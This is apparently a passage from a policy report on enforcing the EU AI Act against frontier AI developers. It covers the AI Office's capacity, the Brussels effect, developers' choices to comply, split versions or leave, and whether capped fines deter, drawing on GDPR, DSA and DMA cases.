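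The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is the closest comparison. It began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Centre for Future Generations figures cited in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The British government also freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. In 2025, at least two members of the AI Office moved there, and Transformer warned that even 160 employees in total might be too few for the AI Office. The comparison isn't exact, because the AI Office must administer a whole law, including copyright duties and advice to companies. The British institute can put more of its effort into testing, but it has no statutory power to make a developer cooperate.

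Before August 2026 the AI Office had no such power either. In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with advanced hacking abilities. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that regulators still depended on companies volunteering access. Anthropic was slower to open its Claude Mythos model to EU institutions and declined to discuss the model's cyber risks with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman said that once its powers began in August it would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. No published account reports whether the Commission has since demanded access.

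The Commission could partly make up for the AI Office's small staff by hiring independent experts to carry out evaluations. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, who specializes in the verification and control of AI systems. But outside experts are scarce, and some of those who know a model best may have worked for its developer or hope to. The Office's staff would still have to decide what to test, and they would have to defend the findings if the developer challenged them in court.

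### The case for independent checks

In November three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, made up of the leaders of EU member states. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check those declarations. According to Uuk's summary, they also want the Commission to follow its requests for information with the rest of its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

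The signatories give evaluation results and the amount of computation used in training as examples of claims to verify. With access to the same version of a model and enough computing power, the AI Office could repeat a developer's safety tests and see whether it got similar results. It could also add tests the developer had not prepared for.

Checking how much computation went into a model is harder, because the finished model carries no reliable record of it. Officials would need to compare the developer's figure with data centre logs, or with bills and hardware records. A developer that understated the figure might appear to fall below the Act's threshold for systemic risk and so avoid the safety duties, unless the Commission classified the model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

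To find an incident that a developer had missed or concealed, the Commission would need records of what the agents did and reports from the organisations they entered, because repeating the developer's tests would not reveal it. Hungary has proposed a network of national contact points for when a provider loses control of a model, which might bring in such reports faster. It also wants a team of independent evaluators who have already passed security checks, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Vetting them in advance could save weeks in an emergency, since a developer has good reason to refuse unvetted outsiders access to its most valuable software.

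Other governments have made requests similar to those in the letter. Finland and Estonia say Europe needs an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. At the ministers' meeting on 1 December, Greece's minister for digital governance, Dimitris Papastergiou, called for the EU to check the safety of AI systems without relying on companies' assurances. Newsit's *Παπαστεργίου* reports that he proposed giving the AI Office computing power from the EU's AI Factories, which are publicly supported computing centres, so that it could test safeguards itself. This would help with repeated tests, which can need a lot of computing power, but the Office would still need specialists to run them.

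The Commission does not appear to have replied publicly to the open letter. On 1 December, Virkkunen promised that the Commission would use its full powers, which answers the call for stronger enforcement, at least in words. She did not say how it would verify what developers tell it.

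## Would developers change their conduct to keep the EU market?

Most frontier developers want European customers and have done some extra work to keep them. Several have signed the Code of Practice, added privacy controls or held back a product until it met European rules. There is much less evidence that the EU market has changed how they train, test or release models elsewhere. Whether it could do so depends mainly on how much it would cost a developer to treat Europe separately, and on how much the rules would delay the developer.

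### The five conditions for a Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article for the way the size of the EU's market spreads its rules to other countries without a treaty or diplomatic pressure. In the *de facto* form, companies apply EU rules to what they sell elsewhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. In the *de jure* form, other governments adopt similar laws. The de facto form matters more here because it could change what an American developer does in America without Congress acting.

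The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, is the usual example of the Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules outside the EU. The effect was only partial. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a count in which 58% of popular websites gave American users two of the law's main rights, to have their data erased and to move it to another service, though US federal law required neither.

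Bradford gives five conditions. The market must be large, the regulator must be able to write and enforce good rules, and the rules must be strict. Their target must be inelastic, meaning a company can't escape the rules by moving the regulated activity elsewhere. The product or conduct must be non-divisible, meaning it is impractical or too expensive for a company to follow one standard in Europe and another abroad.

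Siegmann and Anderljung applied a version of these conditions to the proposed AI Act and tentatively expected parts of it to have a de facto effect. They thought an effect was likely in some cases for the large models that other products build on, depending partly on whether the final Act would cover such models and whether compliance would require changes early in development. The final Act covers them, but the second question is still open.

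Strictness is the easiest condition to meet, because the EU only has to be stricter than other governments on some points. But the rules that could spread are mostly procedures rather than limits on what models can do. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* also finds the Act's coverage of malicious use uneven. The Act deals with biological weapons, for instance, only through the general duties on systemic risk. A developer that followed the Act everywhere would still have to decide for itself how much protection against biological weapons is enough.

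The EU's regulatory capacity looks weaker than Siegmann and Anderljung expected. They assumed that the EU would bring considerable expertise to AI, but the AI Office's safety unit is small. A developer has less reason to change how it works to follow a rule if it doubts that anyone will check its compliance.

The Act's target is inelastic in Bradford's sense. A company can't escape the law by moving a laboratory abroad, because its European customers would stay where they are and the law applies to whoever supplies them. Siegmann and Anderljung also consider demand. If compliance made AI products so expensive or so poor that Europeans stopped buying them, the market would shrink and companies would find it easier to leave. That seems unlikely for businesses that already rely on these models, especially since every supplier faces the same rules. Inelasticity is harder to establish for a model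 that a developer keeps for its own use, because the model has no European customers.

Non-divisibility is the most doubtful condition. Gmeiner (2026), in *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, argues that a developer could build separate models for Europe and the United States, but that maintaining one is considerably cheaper. That is surely right about training, which is too expensive to repeat for one region. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for a rule that forces a company to change something fundamental early in development and then maintain two versions. A ban on certain training data might do this, but a requirement to tell users that they are talking to a machine would not. Siegmann and Anderljung expected rules of the latter kind to have only a weak effect abroad.

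The duties in the AI Act differ a great deal in how easily developers can limit compliance to Europe. Security against theft is hard to limit this way, because a thief who copies a model's weights from a server in Virginia gets the same model that runs in Frankfurt. Safety testing is similar, since a developer that finds a dangerous ability while testing for the EU knows the model has it wherever it runs. But the developer can limit the fix to one region, because many filters and refusals are added after the main training and can be switched on by country. Developers can also send incident reports only to the AI Office. The release date is perhaps the easiest thing to vary by region.

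Later writers disagree about how much of the effect survives. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted worldwide consequences but only a limited Brussels effect. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok (2025) thinks the effect is weaker for AI than for social media or online shopping. Governments now compete through subsidies and export controls, and many want national models trained on their own languages. Mok still considers the European market's size an advantage, and thinks the market is more open to foreign companies than China's.

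On the other side, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, relies on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that cite the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, most often in the United States. But these are companies of all kinds, and most only use AI. A company can also mention a law in its annual report without changing its conduct.

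Few governments have copied the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Canada and Brazil as the major economies that had come closest, and the Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025. CEPA adds that the Brussels effect could return if a few very large companies decided to build a single version to EU specifications, because their suppliers would then have to meet the same requirements. The Act's influence outside the EU therefore depends mostly on what developers decide is in their interest.

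### What Europe is worth to a developer

The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, and few other markets have both as many people and as much income. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, warns that developers might leave the smaller UK market rather than accept requirements they don't already meet. It therefore considers a Brussels effect more likely than a "London effect".

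The leading developers don't appear to publish how much of their revenue comes from the EU, but Anthropic's share prospectus gives an upper limit for that company. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports total revenue of $4.59 billion, so about $1.5 billion came from outside the United States. The EU's share must be smaller, since that amount includes revenue from Britain, Japan and India. If the EU brought in half of it, the EU would account for about a sixth of Anthropic's revenue.

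User numbers suggest a much larger share, but they are a poor guide to revenue. Anthropic said in 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of its model Claude came from outside the United States. But subscriptions brought in less than a fifth of its revenue that year, and most of the rest came from businesses that pay by usage. Many consumers pay nothing. OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026) counts free accounts in the share of each country's population that uses ChatGPT, which is reasonable for measuring reach.

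The evidence on OpenAI's European income is mixed. *OpenAI's 'flatlining' subs in Europe* (Edwards, 2025) reported Deutsche Bank's warning that consumer spending on ChatGPT subscriptions in the major European markets had not grown for four months. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Business Subscriptions In EMEA Have Grown Six-Fold* (Jain, 2026) reported that business subscriptions in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown six-fold by March 2026, with Europe contributing the most. These reports can both be true because households and employers buy different products. Neither gives Europe's share of OpenAI's total income.

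Fast growth increases the sums at stake even if the share of revenue from abroad stays the same. Anthropic's revenue reached $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If a third still came from abroad, that would be $11 billion. Anthropic would notice losing the EU's part of that, but it would keep most of its business.

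The decision to stay or leave depends on how much European sales add after the cost of serving them. A company can lose money overall, as Anthropic did in 2025, and still gain from each extra European customer, because it has to pay for training whether or not Europeans use the model. The EU also has influence that revenue doesn't measure, through the partners that sell the models. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, which have large European businesses of their own. They would probably stop offering a model that the Commission had ordered off the market, whatever its developer wanted.

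### Comply, split or leave

A developer that intends to obey EU law can follow it worldwide, make a separate version for Europe, or leave. In an example with invented numbers, the developer earns a profit of 10 in the EU. Complying worldwide costs 2, and a separate European version costs 3 because it means maintaining two products. The developer therefore complies worldwide, which is the simplest form of the Brussels effect.

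Suppose compliance also delays the launch, for example because outside experts need several weeks to test the model. A worldwide delay costs the developer 12 in lost sales and lost ground to competitors, while a delay only in Europe costs 2.4.

| Option | Cost without a delay | Cost with a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Comply worldwide | 2 | 2 + 12 = 14 |
| Separate, later EU version | 3 | 3 + 2.4 = 5.4 |
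| Leave the EU | 10 in lost profit | 10 in lost profit |

If the developer releases a separate version for the EU, Europeans get the model late, perhaps with extra safeguards, while everyone else gets it on the original date and conditions. The EU keeps its supplier and enforces its law at home, but it does not change the developer's conduct elsewhere.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact cost of the delay. Let *D* be the cost of a worldwide delay, and let a delay in Europe alone cost a fifth of that, as in the example. Complying worldwide costs 2 + *D* and a separate version costs 3 + 0.2*D*, so the separate version is cheaper once *D* exceeds 1.25. Leaving costs 10, so it becomes the cheapest option only once *D* exceeds 35. Between those two values, the developer stays and launches late in Europe.

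If a duty is non-divisible, the developer can't choose a separate version. Complying worldwide would cost it 2 + *D* and leaving would cost it 10, so it complies if *D* is below 8 and leaves if *D* is above 8. With the table's delay cost of 12, it would leave. The rules most able to change a developer's conduct everywhere are therefore also the most likely to drive it out of Europe.

The EU can influence some of these costs. If a developer knows in advance which tests the AI Office will accept, it can run them while it is still training a model, which shortens the delay. The Office's August 2026 guidance on external evaluations may help. If other governments accepted the same tests, a developer would also save less by keeping a separate European process. Vague or changing requirements keep a developer from finishing the work early and give it more reason to release in Europe last.

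The model leaves out the option of breaking the law and risking a fine. It also treats safety work purely as a cost, although some customers may prefer a product that meets EU rules. Siegmann and Anderljung count this preference as a reason to offer the compliant version outside the EU. A bank in Canada, for example, might ask its supplier for the same assurances European banks receive. If enough customers did so, complying worldwide could pay for itself.

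### Blocks, refusals and late launches

Italy came closest to testing what a leading developer does when it loses access to a European market. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The Garante said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy and restored it about four weeks later. By then it had added an age check for Italians, a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training, and clearer information about privacy.

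In the same week, OpenAI gave users worldwide a setting to keep their conversations out of training. The company said it had worked on the setting for months and that the Italian order was not the reason for it. If the order did speed up the release, that would be a small Brussels effect, but the change cost OpenAI little, delayed nothing and did not affect how the company tested its models for dangerous abilities.

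Lost sales can hardly explain why OpenAI responded so quickly to Italy's 2023 block. When the Garante fined it €15 million in December 2024, OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. It challenged the fine in court but continued to serve Italy. In 2023 it probably worried more that authorities in larger countries would do the same. A block in one member state can therefore put more pressure on a company than the loss of sales there would, as long as the company believes other states may join.

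The Garante had less success with the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In January 2025 it asked how DeepSeek's chatbot handled personal data. The companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante then ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but anyone could still download the model itself. DeepSeek had no large European business to protect, which may be why it conceded little. It may also have misunderstood the law, since the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

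In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which work with images as well as text, in the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for its Llama 3.2 models later that year gave individuals and companies based in the EU no rights to the multimodal versions, although Europeans could still use other companies' products built on them. The decision fits the calculation well, since Meta released the models elsewhere on its own schedule. But the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply, and Meta was in a dispute with privacy regulators over training on Europeans' posts. It may also have hoped that a visible loss would persuade politicians to relax the rules.

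Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta stayed in the EU, where it earns a great deal from advertising, and remained bound by the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rules on copyright. This suggests that xAI found the safety commitments acceptable, or at least less objectionable than limits on training data.

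The companies that signed the whole Code are better evidence that developers want good relations with Brussels. OpenAI's *The next chapter for AI in the EU* advertises that the company was the first American laboratory to do so. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already published safety policies that partly overlapped with the Code, so signing may have required few changes. Signing also made it easier for them to show that they comply with the Act. To tell whether the Code changed their conduct, an outsider would need to know of any tests or security measures they added because of it.

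Late launches are more common than refusals. In June 2024, Apple said it would withhold Apple Intelligence features from the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires Apple to open parts of its systems to rivals. European iPhone users received most of the features in spring 2025, about five months after Americans. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, two months later than in most other countries, after the Irish data protection authority had raised questions. OpenAI's video generator Sora also arrived in the EU more than two months late.

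These delays may have had causes other than regulation. Apple was still adding French, German and other languages, which would have held the features back for many Europeans anyway. A company short of computing power may also prefer to serve its home market first. Advertising in ChatGPT began in the United States in February 2026 and in Europe in August, according to Searchlab (2026), and American companies often launch new lines of business at home first. They also have an interest in blaming the EU for a delay, because impatient customers can then put pressure on regulators.

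None of these companies postponed its American launch until the European one was ready, as the calculation predicts when a delay is expensive. However, most of the disputes concerned privacy or competition, and they began before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The test would be a case where the Commission demanded a safety measure that a developer could not limit to Europe.

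### Whether a market matters in a race

Some critics doubt that the threat of losing European revenue would do much to change the conduct of companies that believe they are racing to build AI far more capable than today's. If the winner will dominate the industry, a lead of a few months could be worth more than all sales in Europe. Investors might replace the lost income, as might the US government if it came to see the technology as a matter of national security. On this view, strict European rules would only leave Europe with older models while the race continued elsewhere.

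But the race is very expensive. Mint puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing power, at $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030. That is roughly $100 billion a year, while the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic says it can't cancel many parts of these agreements, or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. A company with such bills would find it hard to give up even a tenth of its sales. Investors have covered large losses so far, partly because they expected revenue to grow, and leaving a large market would give them reason to expect less growth.

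Competition also makes leaving more costly. If Anthropic withdrew from the EU and OpenAI stayed, European businesses would move to OpenAI and build their software around its models. Anthropic would lose more than a year's profit, because some of those customers would never come back. OpenAI, its closest rival, would also have more money for its next model. This pressure would disappear if all the leading developers found the same rule intolerable and left together.

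In the calculation, a race mainly makes a delay more damaging to the developer. That makes worldwide compliance much less attractive, but the damage would have to be extreme before leaving the EU was better than releasing a European version late. The critics are therefore probably right that the EU market won't slow the race, but too quick to conclude that developers would abandon Europe. A developer could also keep its most capable model for its own research and sell Europeans a weaker one, which would give the EU little market leverage over the model that matters most.

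The threat of a ban also has to be believable. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that most of the economic value of frontier AI may go to its users rather than its developers, because competition keeps prices down. If so, a ban would cost European businesses more than the company it was meant to punish. In a game-theoretic model by Papyshev and colleagues, strict rules are rational for the EU only if they burden foreign companies more than local ones and the foreign technological lead is significant but not overwhelming. If the lead is overwhelming, the EU has too much to lose from being cut off.

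Their model covers only the tradeoff between local companies' market share and access to the best technology. A government that also feared a catastrophe might accept a larger economic loss. The Commission could also keep that loss small by restricting one AI model and leaving the developer's older ones on sale. Customers could then use the older models, though they would still depend on American suppliers. The developer would lose only the extra revenue that the new model would have earned.

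### Models that anyone can download

A sales ban works poorly on a model whose weights the developer has published. An order to stop distribution closes one source, but a European can still download a copy from a server abroad or get one from a colleague.

The threat of losing the market is also weaker against a developer that gives its model away, because it earns little from European users directly. If its profit from the EU were 1 instead of 10, it would leave rather than spend 2 on worldwide compliance, even if compliance caused no delay. It may gain in other ways, for instance when users of the free model later pay for a hosted version. But a company such as DeepSeek has little in Europe that the Commission could take away. Meta has much more to lose there, but mostly in advertising, which a ban on one of its models would not affect.

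A developer can try to stay outside the Act by excluding the EU in its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the European market, that company counts as the model's provider. The duties still apply, but they fall on a business that did not train the model and may not have the records to document it. Many European companies would therefore choose a different model. The original developer could lose some influence and future customers as a result, which gives it a small incentive to stay in the EU market.

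Regulators can also turn to intermediaries. DeepSeek became less convenient for ordinary users when its app disappeared from two app stores, and websites that host models or cloud companies that rent out computers could remove a model in the same way. This is more effective for the largest models, which need expensive hardware that few people own, than for small models that can run on a laptop.

Banning a downloadable model mostly affects people who obey the law. A hospital or bank would stop using it almost at once, while a criminal who had already downloaded it could continue, perhaps after removing its safeguards. So for downloadable models, the prospect of losing the EU market has to influence the developer before it publishes the weights.

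## Are the fines large and likely enough to deter?

The largest fine the Commission can impose under the AI Act is probably enough to make a frontier developer hand over documents, but probably too small to make one postpone an important launch. Under three older EU laws, large cases have typically taken more than two years to reach a fine. In Ireland, which has imposed the biggest privacy fines, companies have paid less than 1% of the total amount fined.

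### Becker's condition

The idea that a sanction must outweigh the gain from a breach, after allowing for the odds that it arrives, goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats lawbreaking as a gamble that people take when it pays. For fines, the condition shortens to

*p* × *f* > *G*

where *f* is the fine, *G* is again the gain and *p* combines the chances of detection and punishment. For a company that cares only about averages, a fine of €100 million that offenders pay one time in ten weighs as much as a certain fine of €10 million.

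Becker pointed out that a government could save money by catching few offenders and punishing them severely, because inspectors are expensive and raising the statutory fine costs almost nothing. The EU can't do this with AI developers because the AI Act caps fines. Once a fine reaches the cap, the EU can increase deterrence only by making detection and punishment more likely.

Delay weakens a fine too, because the company can use the money in the meantime. If it earns a return of *r* a year and pays after *t* years, the condition becomes

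*p* × *f* ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ > *G*.

For a company that earns a 10% annual return on its money, a €100 million fine is equivalent to paying about €80 million today if it pays after 28 months, and €47 million if it pays after eight years. A developer racing its competitors may discount later costs more steeply, because money for computing power is worth most to it now.

Very large harms are harder to deter. To make a company take the full harm into account, the fine would have to equal the harm divided by the chance of punishment. If an accident caused €10 billion of damage and the authorities punished one such accident in ten, the fine would have to be €100 billion. But no company can pay more than it owns. Once a disaster is bad enough for the fine to take everything, the company has no extra financial reason to avoid one a hundred times worse. A cap on fines has the same effect at a much lower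 level of harm.

The AI Act avoids part of this problem because the Commission can fine a company for neglecting a duty even if no harm follows. The fine then only has to exceed what the company gained from the neglect. That gain may be small if the company only saved the cost of some tests, or very large if the tests would have delayed a launch.

### What 3% of turnover amounts to

The 3% cap applies to turnover in the previous financial year, which is a small base for a fast-growing company. Run rates, which scale current revenue up to a full year, give a rough idea of the effect.

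| | Run rate for 2025 | 3% of it | Latest reported run rate in 2026 | Cap as a share of the latest run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | over $20 billion | $0.6 billion | near $70 billion | about 0.9% |
| Anthropic | about $9 billion | $0.27 billion | over $65 billion | about 0.4% |

The latest run rates are uncertain. Axios attributed OpenAI's to unnamed sources in September, and Reuters attributed Anthropic's to a single unnamed source in August. Run rates also only approximate turnover. For Anthropic the gap is large, because it sold much less at the start of 2025 than at the end. Its share prospectus reports 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion, so the Commission could fine it at most about $138 million in 2026. That is 0.2% of the latest run rate and about one ten-thousandth of the valuation at which Anthropic was preparing to list its shares.

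Growth gives the Commission a reason to wait, because the maximum fine depends on the previous year's revenue. In EU competition law, that means the year before the decision, and the AI Act uses similar wording. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, so the maximum fine in 2027 could be at least $990 million, about seven times the 2026 maximum. But Anthropic would also be a larger business by then, and the breach may have helped it grow.

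Christoph estimates that Alphabet could be fined more than €9 billion for the same breach, over 15 times OpenAI's maximum. The limit is based on the whole group's turnover, although Google's AI models bring in only part of it. A laboratory with rich investors but hardly any customers would risk only €15 million, the cap for companies with little turnover, however much it spent on training.

Suppose OpenAI could launch a model a month earlier by skipping tests. At a run rate of $70 billion, a month's revenue is about $5.8 billion. If a tenth of that were profit the company would not otherwise have earned, it would gain about $580 million. A $600 million fine would then deter it only if it expected at least a 97% chance of paying. If turnover in the base year had already reached $70 billion, the maximum fine would be $2.1 billion, and a 28% chance of paying it would be enough to deter the company.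 The one-tenth share is invented, and a month's lead over competitors could be worth much more.

A breach that only saves money is easier to deter. If Anthropic saved $20 million by testing a model less thoroughly, without launching it any sooner, the expected cost of a $138 million fine would exceed the savings as long as the chance of being fined was above about 15%. Withholding documents saves even less, unless they would reveal a more serious breach.

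These examples assume the maximum fine, and the Commission has usually stayed far below it. In July 2026 it fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which allows fines of up to 6% of annual turnover. The fine was roughly 0.5% of the turnover of AliExpress's parent company, Alibaba, or about a twelfth of the maximum. A twelfth of OpenAI's maximum would be $50 million. According to Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures*, the Commission reduced the AliExpress fine partly because the law was new. The AI Act is newer, so a first fine under it may be lenient for the same reason.

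A fine can also hurt a company in ways these sums leave out. Customers may trust the developer less, and people it has harmed may use the Commission's findings when they sue. A company about to list its shares would have to explain the case to investors. These effects would be largest for a serious safety failure and small for a late document.

### How long the cases take

National regulators enforce the GDPR, which allows fines of up to 4% of turnover. The Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which allows fines of up to 10%, and enforces the DSA against the largest platforms. The table covers every DSA and DMA fine up to July 2026 and three of the largest GDPR cases.

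| Law | Company | Case opened | Decision | Months | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Meta | August 2020 | May 2023 | 33 | €1.2 billion |
| GDPR | TikTok | September 2021 | April 2025 | 43 | €530 million |
| GDPR | Google | February 2020 | September 2026 | 79 | €403 million |
| DSA | X | December 2023 | December 2025 | 24 | €120 million |
| DSA | Temu | October 2024 | May 2026 | 19 | €200 million |
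| DSA | AliExpress | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 | €550 million |
| DMA | Apple | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 | €500 million |
| DMA | Meta | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 | €200 million |
| DMA | Google | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 | €890 million |

The amounts come from *Fines*, a list kept by Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission; from that regulator's announcement of the Google decision; and from two news reports. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) gives the DSA fines, and the Irish Examiner's *Google hit with €890m fine by EU* gives the DMA fines. The Irish list doesn't include the dates inquiries opened, so the table takes those for Meta and TikTok from the inquiry numbers, which appear to contain the year and month.

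The median case took 28 months, which probably understates how long cases take because unfinished ones are excluded. inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht* counts more than a dozen DSA proceedings and 20 preliminary findings of a breach, but fines against only three companies. Some of the other proceedings have been running for years. The Commission replies to critics that its decisions have to survive in court, and that it wants better services more than fines.

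Christoph expects the AI Act to avoid some of the GDPR's delays because the Commission imposes the fines itself rather than depending on 27 national authorities. The cases in the table give this some support, since the Commission's six took between 13 and 28 months and the three Irish ones between 33 and 79. In the slowest, the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google for its handling of location data between May 2018 and February 2020, so the fine came more than six years after the last conduct in question.

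Even 13 months is a long time for a frontier model. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and began to roll out GPT-6 Astra 13 months later, with several versions in between. Anthropic followed Claude Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 after about two months. If the Commission opened a case under the AI Act in January 2027 and took as long as it did with AliExpress, it would decide in May 2029. By then, an order to withdraw the model would affect few customers.

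A late fine loses less of its effect than a late order, because the company still exists and has to test and report on each new model. Its managers would know that the Commission could fine it for breaches from several years earlier. But if the breach helped the company win customers in 2027, it would have profited from them for two years before learning the size of the fine.

### What companies have paid

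The Irish regulator has imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines because Google, Meta and TikTok have their European head offices in Ireland, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*. By April 2026 it had imposed €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million. A fine on Google in September raised the total to about €4.5 billion, but the amount collected had barely changed, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

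Under Irish law, a fine is not payable until a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection. Large technology companies went to court over 13 of 15 decisions against them, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026). Meta paid a €17 million fine in 2022 for failing to show how it protected users' data, and that payment makes up most of what the regulator has collected. Many of the others who paid were Irish public bodies and small organisations, including a credit union that owed €5,000.

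Appealing a fine is worthwhile even for a company that expects to lose, because it delays payment. In April 2026 Meta was still contesting a €1.2 billion fine, the largest under the GDPR, imposed in May 2023 for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. If Meta earns 5% a year on that money, each year of delay is worth €60 million, far more than it is likely to spend on lawyers.

AI developers would have less to gain from delay. The Commission does not need a court to confirm its fines, and under the EU's financial rules a company that challenges one must either pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. Even so, it takes years to settle whether a fine will stand. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over the conditions it set for makers of Android phones, and a court cut the fine by about 5% in 2022. The EU's highest court confirmed the remaining €4.1 billion in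 July 2026, according to Journal du Net's *La Commission irlandaise pour la protection des données inflige à Google*. In 2024 a court annulled another Google fine, of €1.49 billion. Both cases fell under general competition law, and the courts have had less time to review fines under the DSA and DMA.

Companies sometimes stop contesting fines. In September 2026, TikTok dropped its appeal against a £12.7 million fine that the British regulator had imposed in 2023 over children's data, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026).

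### What companies have changed

Companies have often changed their conduct during an investigation, before any fine. In November 2026 Meta accepted binding commitments under the DSA on how people report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram. Reporting will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and users will be able to explain their objections when the company removes a post, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. The Commission had opened the case in April 2024 and published preliminary findings in October 2025. A fine could have exceeded €12 billion, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. That threat may well have persuaded Meta, though a simpler form is a small concession for a company of its size.

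TikTok also acted early, starting to store Europeans' data in European data centres in 2023, two years into the Irish inquiry and two years before the fine. The regulator still ordered it to stop unlawful transfers to China within six months (Engadget, *TikTok fined $602 million for illegally sending European user data to China*). In June 2026 the regulator was reconsidering that ban after a court ruling (The Irish Times, *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*, 2026). During the inquiry TikTok said it kept no European data on servers in China, but it later admitted it had found some there. The AI Office could easily face the same problem with a developer that doesn't know what its agents have done.

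Google says it began changing how it handles location data in 2019, before the Irish inquiry opened but after consumer groups had complained. Neither Google nor TikTok is a clear example of deterrence, because both also had privacy critics in other countries and commercial reasons to look trustworthy. Christoph argues that in the DSA's first year, when there were no fines, platforms began to take the law seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing findings. If that is right, counting fines understates the effect of enforcement.

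The AliExpress and Temu cases are the closest to AI developers' safety duties, because in both the Commission punished a company for assessing its risks badly. It found that AliExpress had not realistically compared the number of its human moderators with their workload. AliExpress had already made binding commitments in June 2025, but according to Jahangir the Commission found that they lacked measurable targets and external verification. An AI developer's promise to "strengthen monitoring" could have the same flaws.

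Companies have responded to fines with action plans, but it is too early to tell whether the plans work. Temu promised stronger action after its €200 million fine, and the Commission backed its plan in October 2026, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). A month later, Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) reported new preliminary findings that the company did too little to keep unsafe products off its site. The findings may largely concern conduct before the fine. X also submitted a plan, which the Commission accepted after clarifications, although the board of national regulators had thought parts of it insufficient.

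AliExpress had three months after its fine to propose a plan, and the board and the Commission then had a month each to respond, according to the Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026). On that timetable, the Commission would decide in December 2026, 33 months after it opened the case, what AliExpress has to change.

The DMA can also force a company to change something it values. Google says it has had to remove live prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants from its search results to comply. Google has an interest in making the law look harmful to users, but it is unlikely to have removed the features if the law had no force.

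### Alternatives to a single large fine

Daily penalties discourage delay because the total grows until the company complies. The threat of them may have worked on Apple, which appealed its €500 million fine under the DMA but changed its EU App Store terms in June 2025, on the day a deadline expired and daily penalties became possible. The Commission probably has no power to impose such penalties on providers of general-purpose models. If it could charge OpenAI 5% of average daily turnover, as the DSA allows for companies it covers, the penalty would be about $2.7 million a day on annual turnover of $20 billion. After seven months, the total would exceed the largest single fine.

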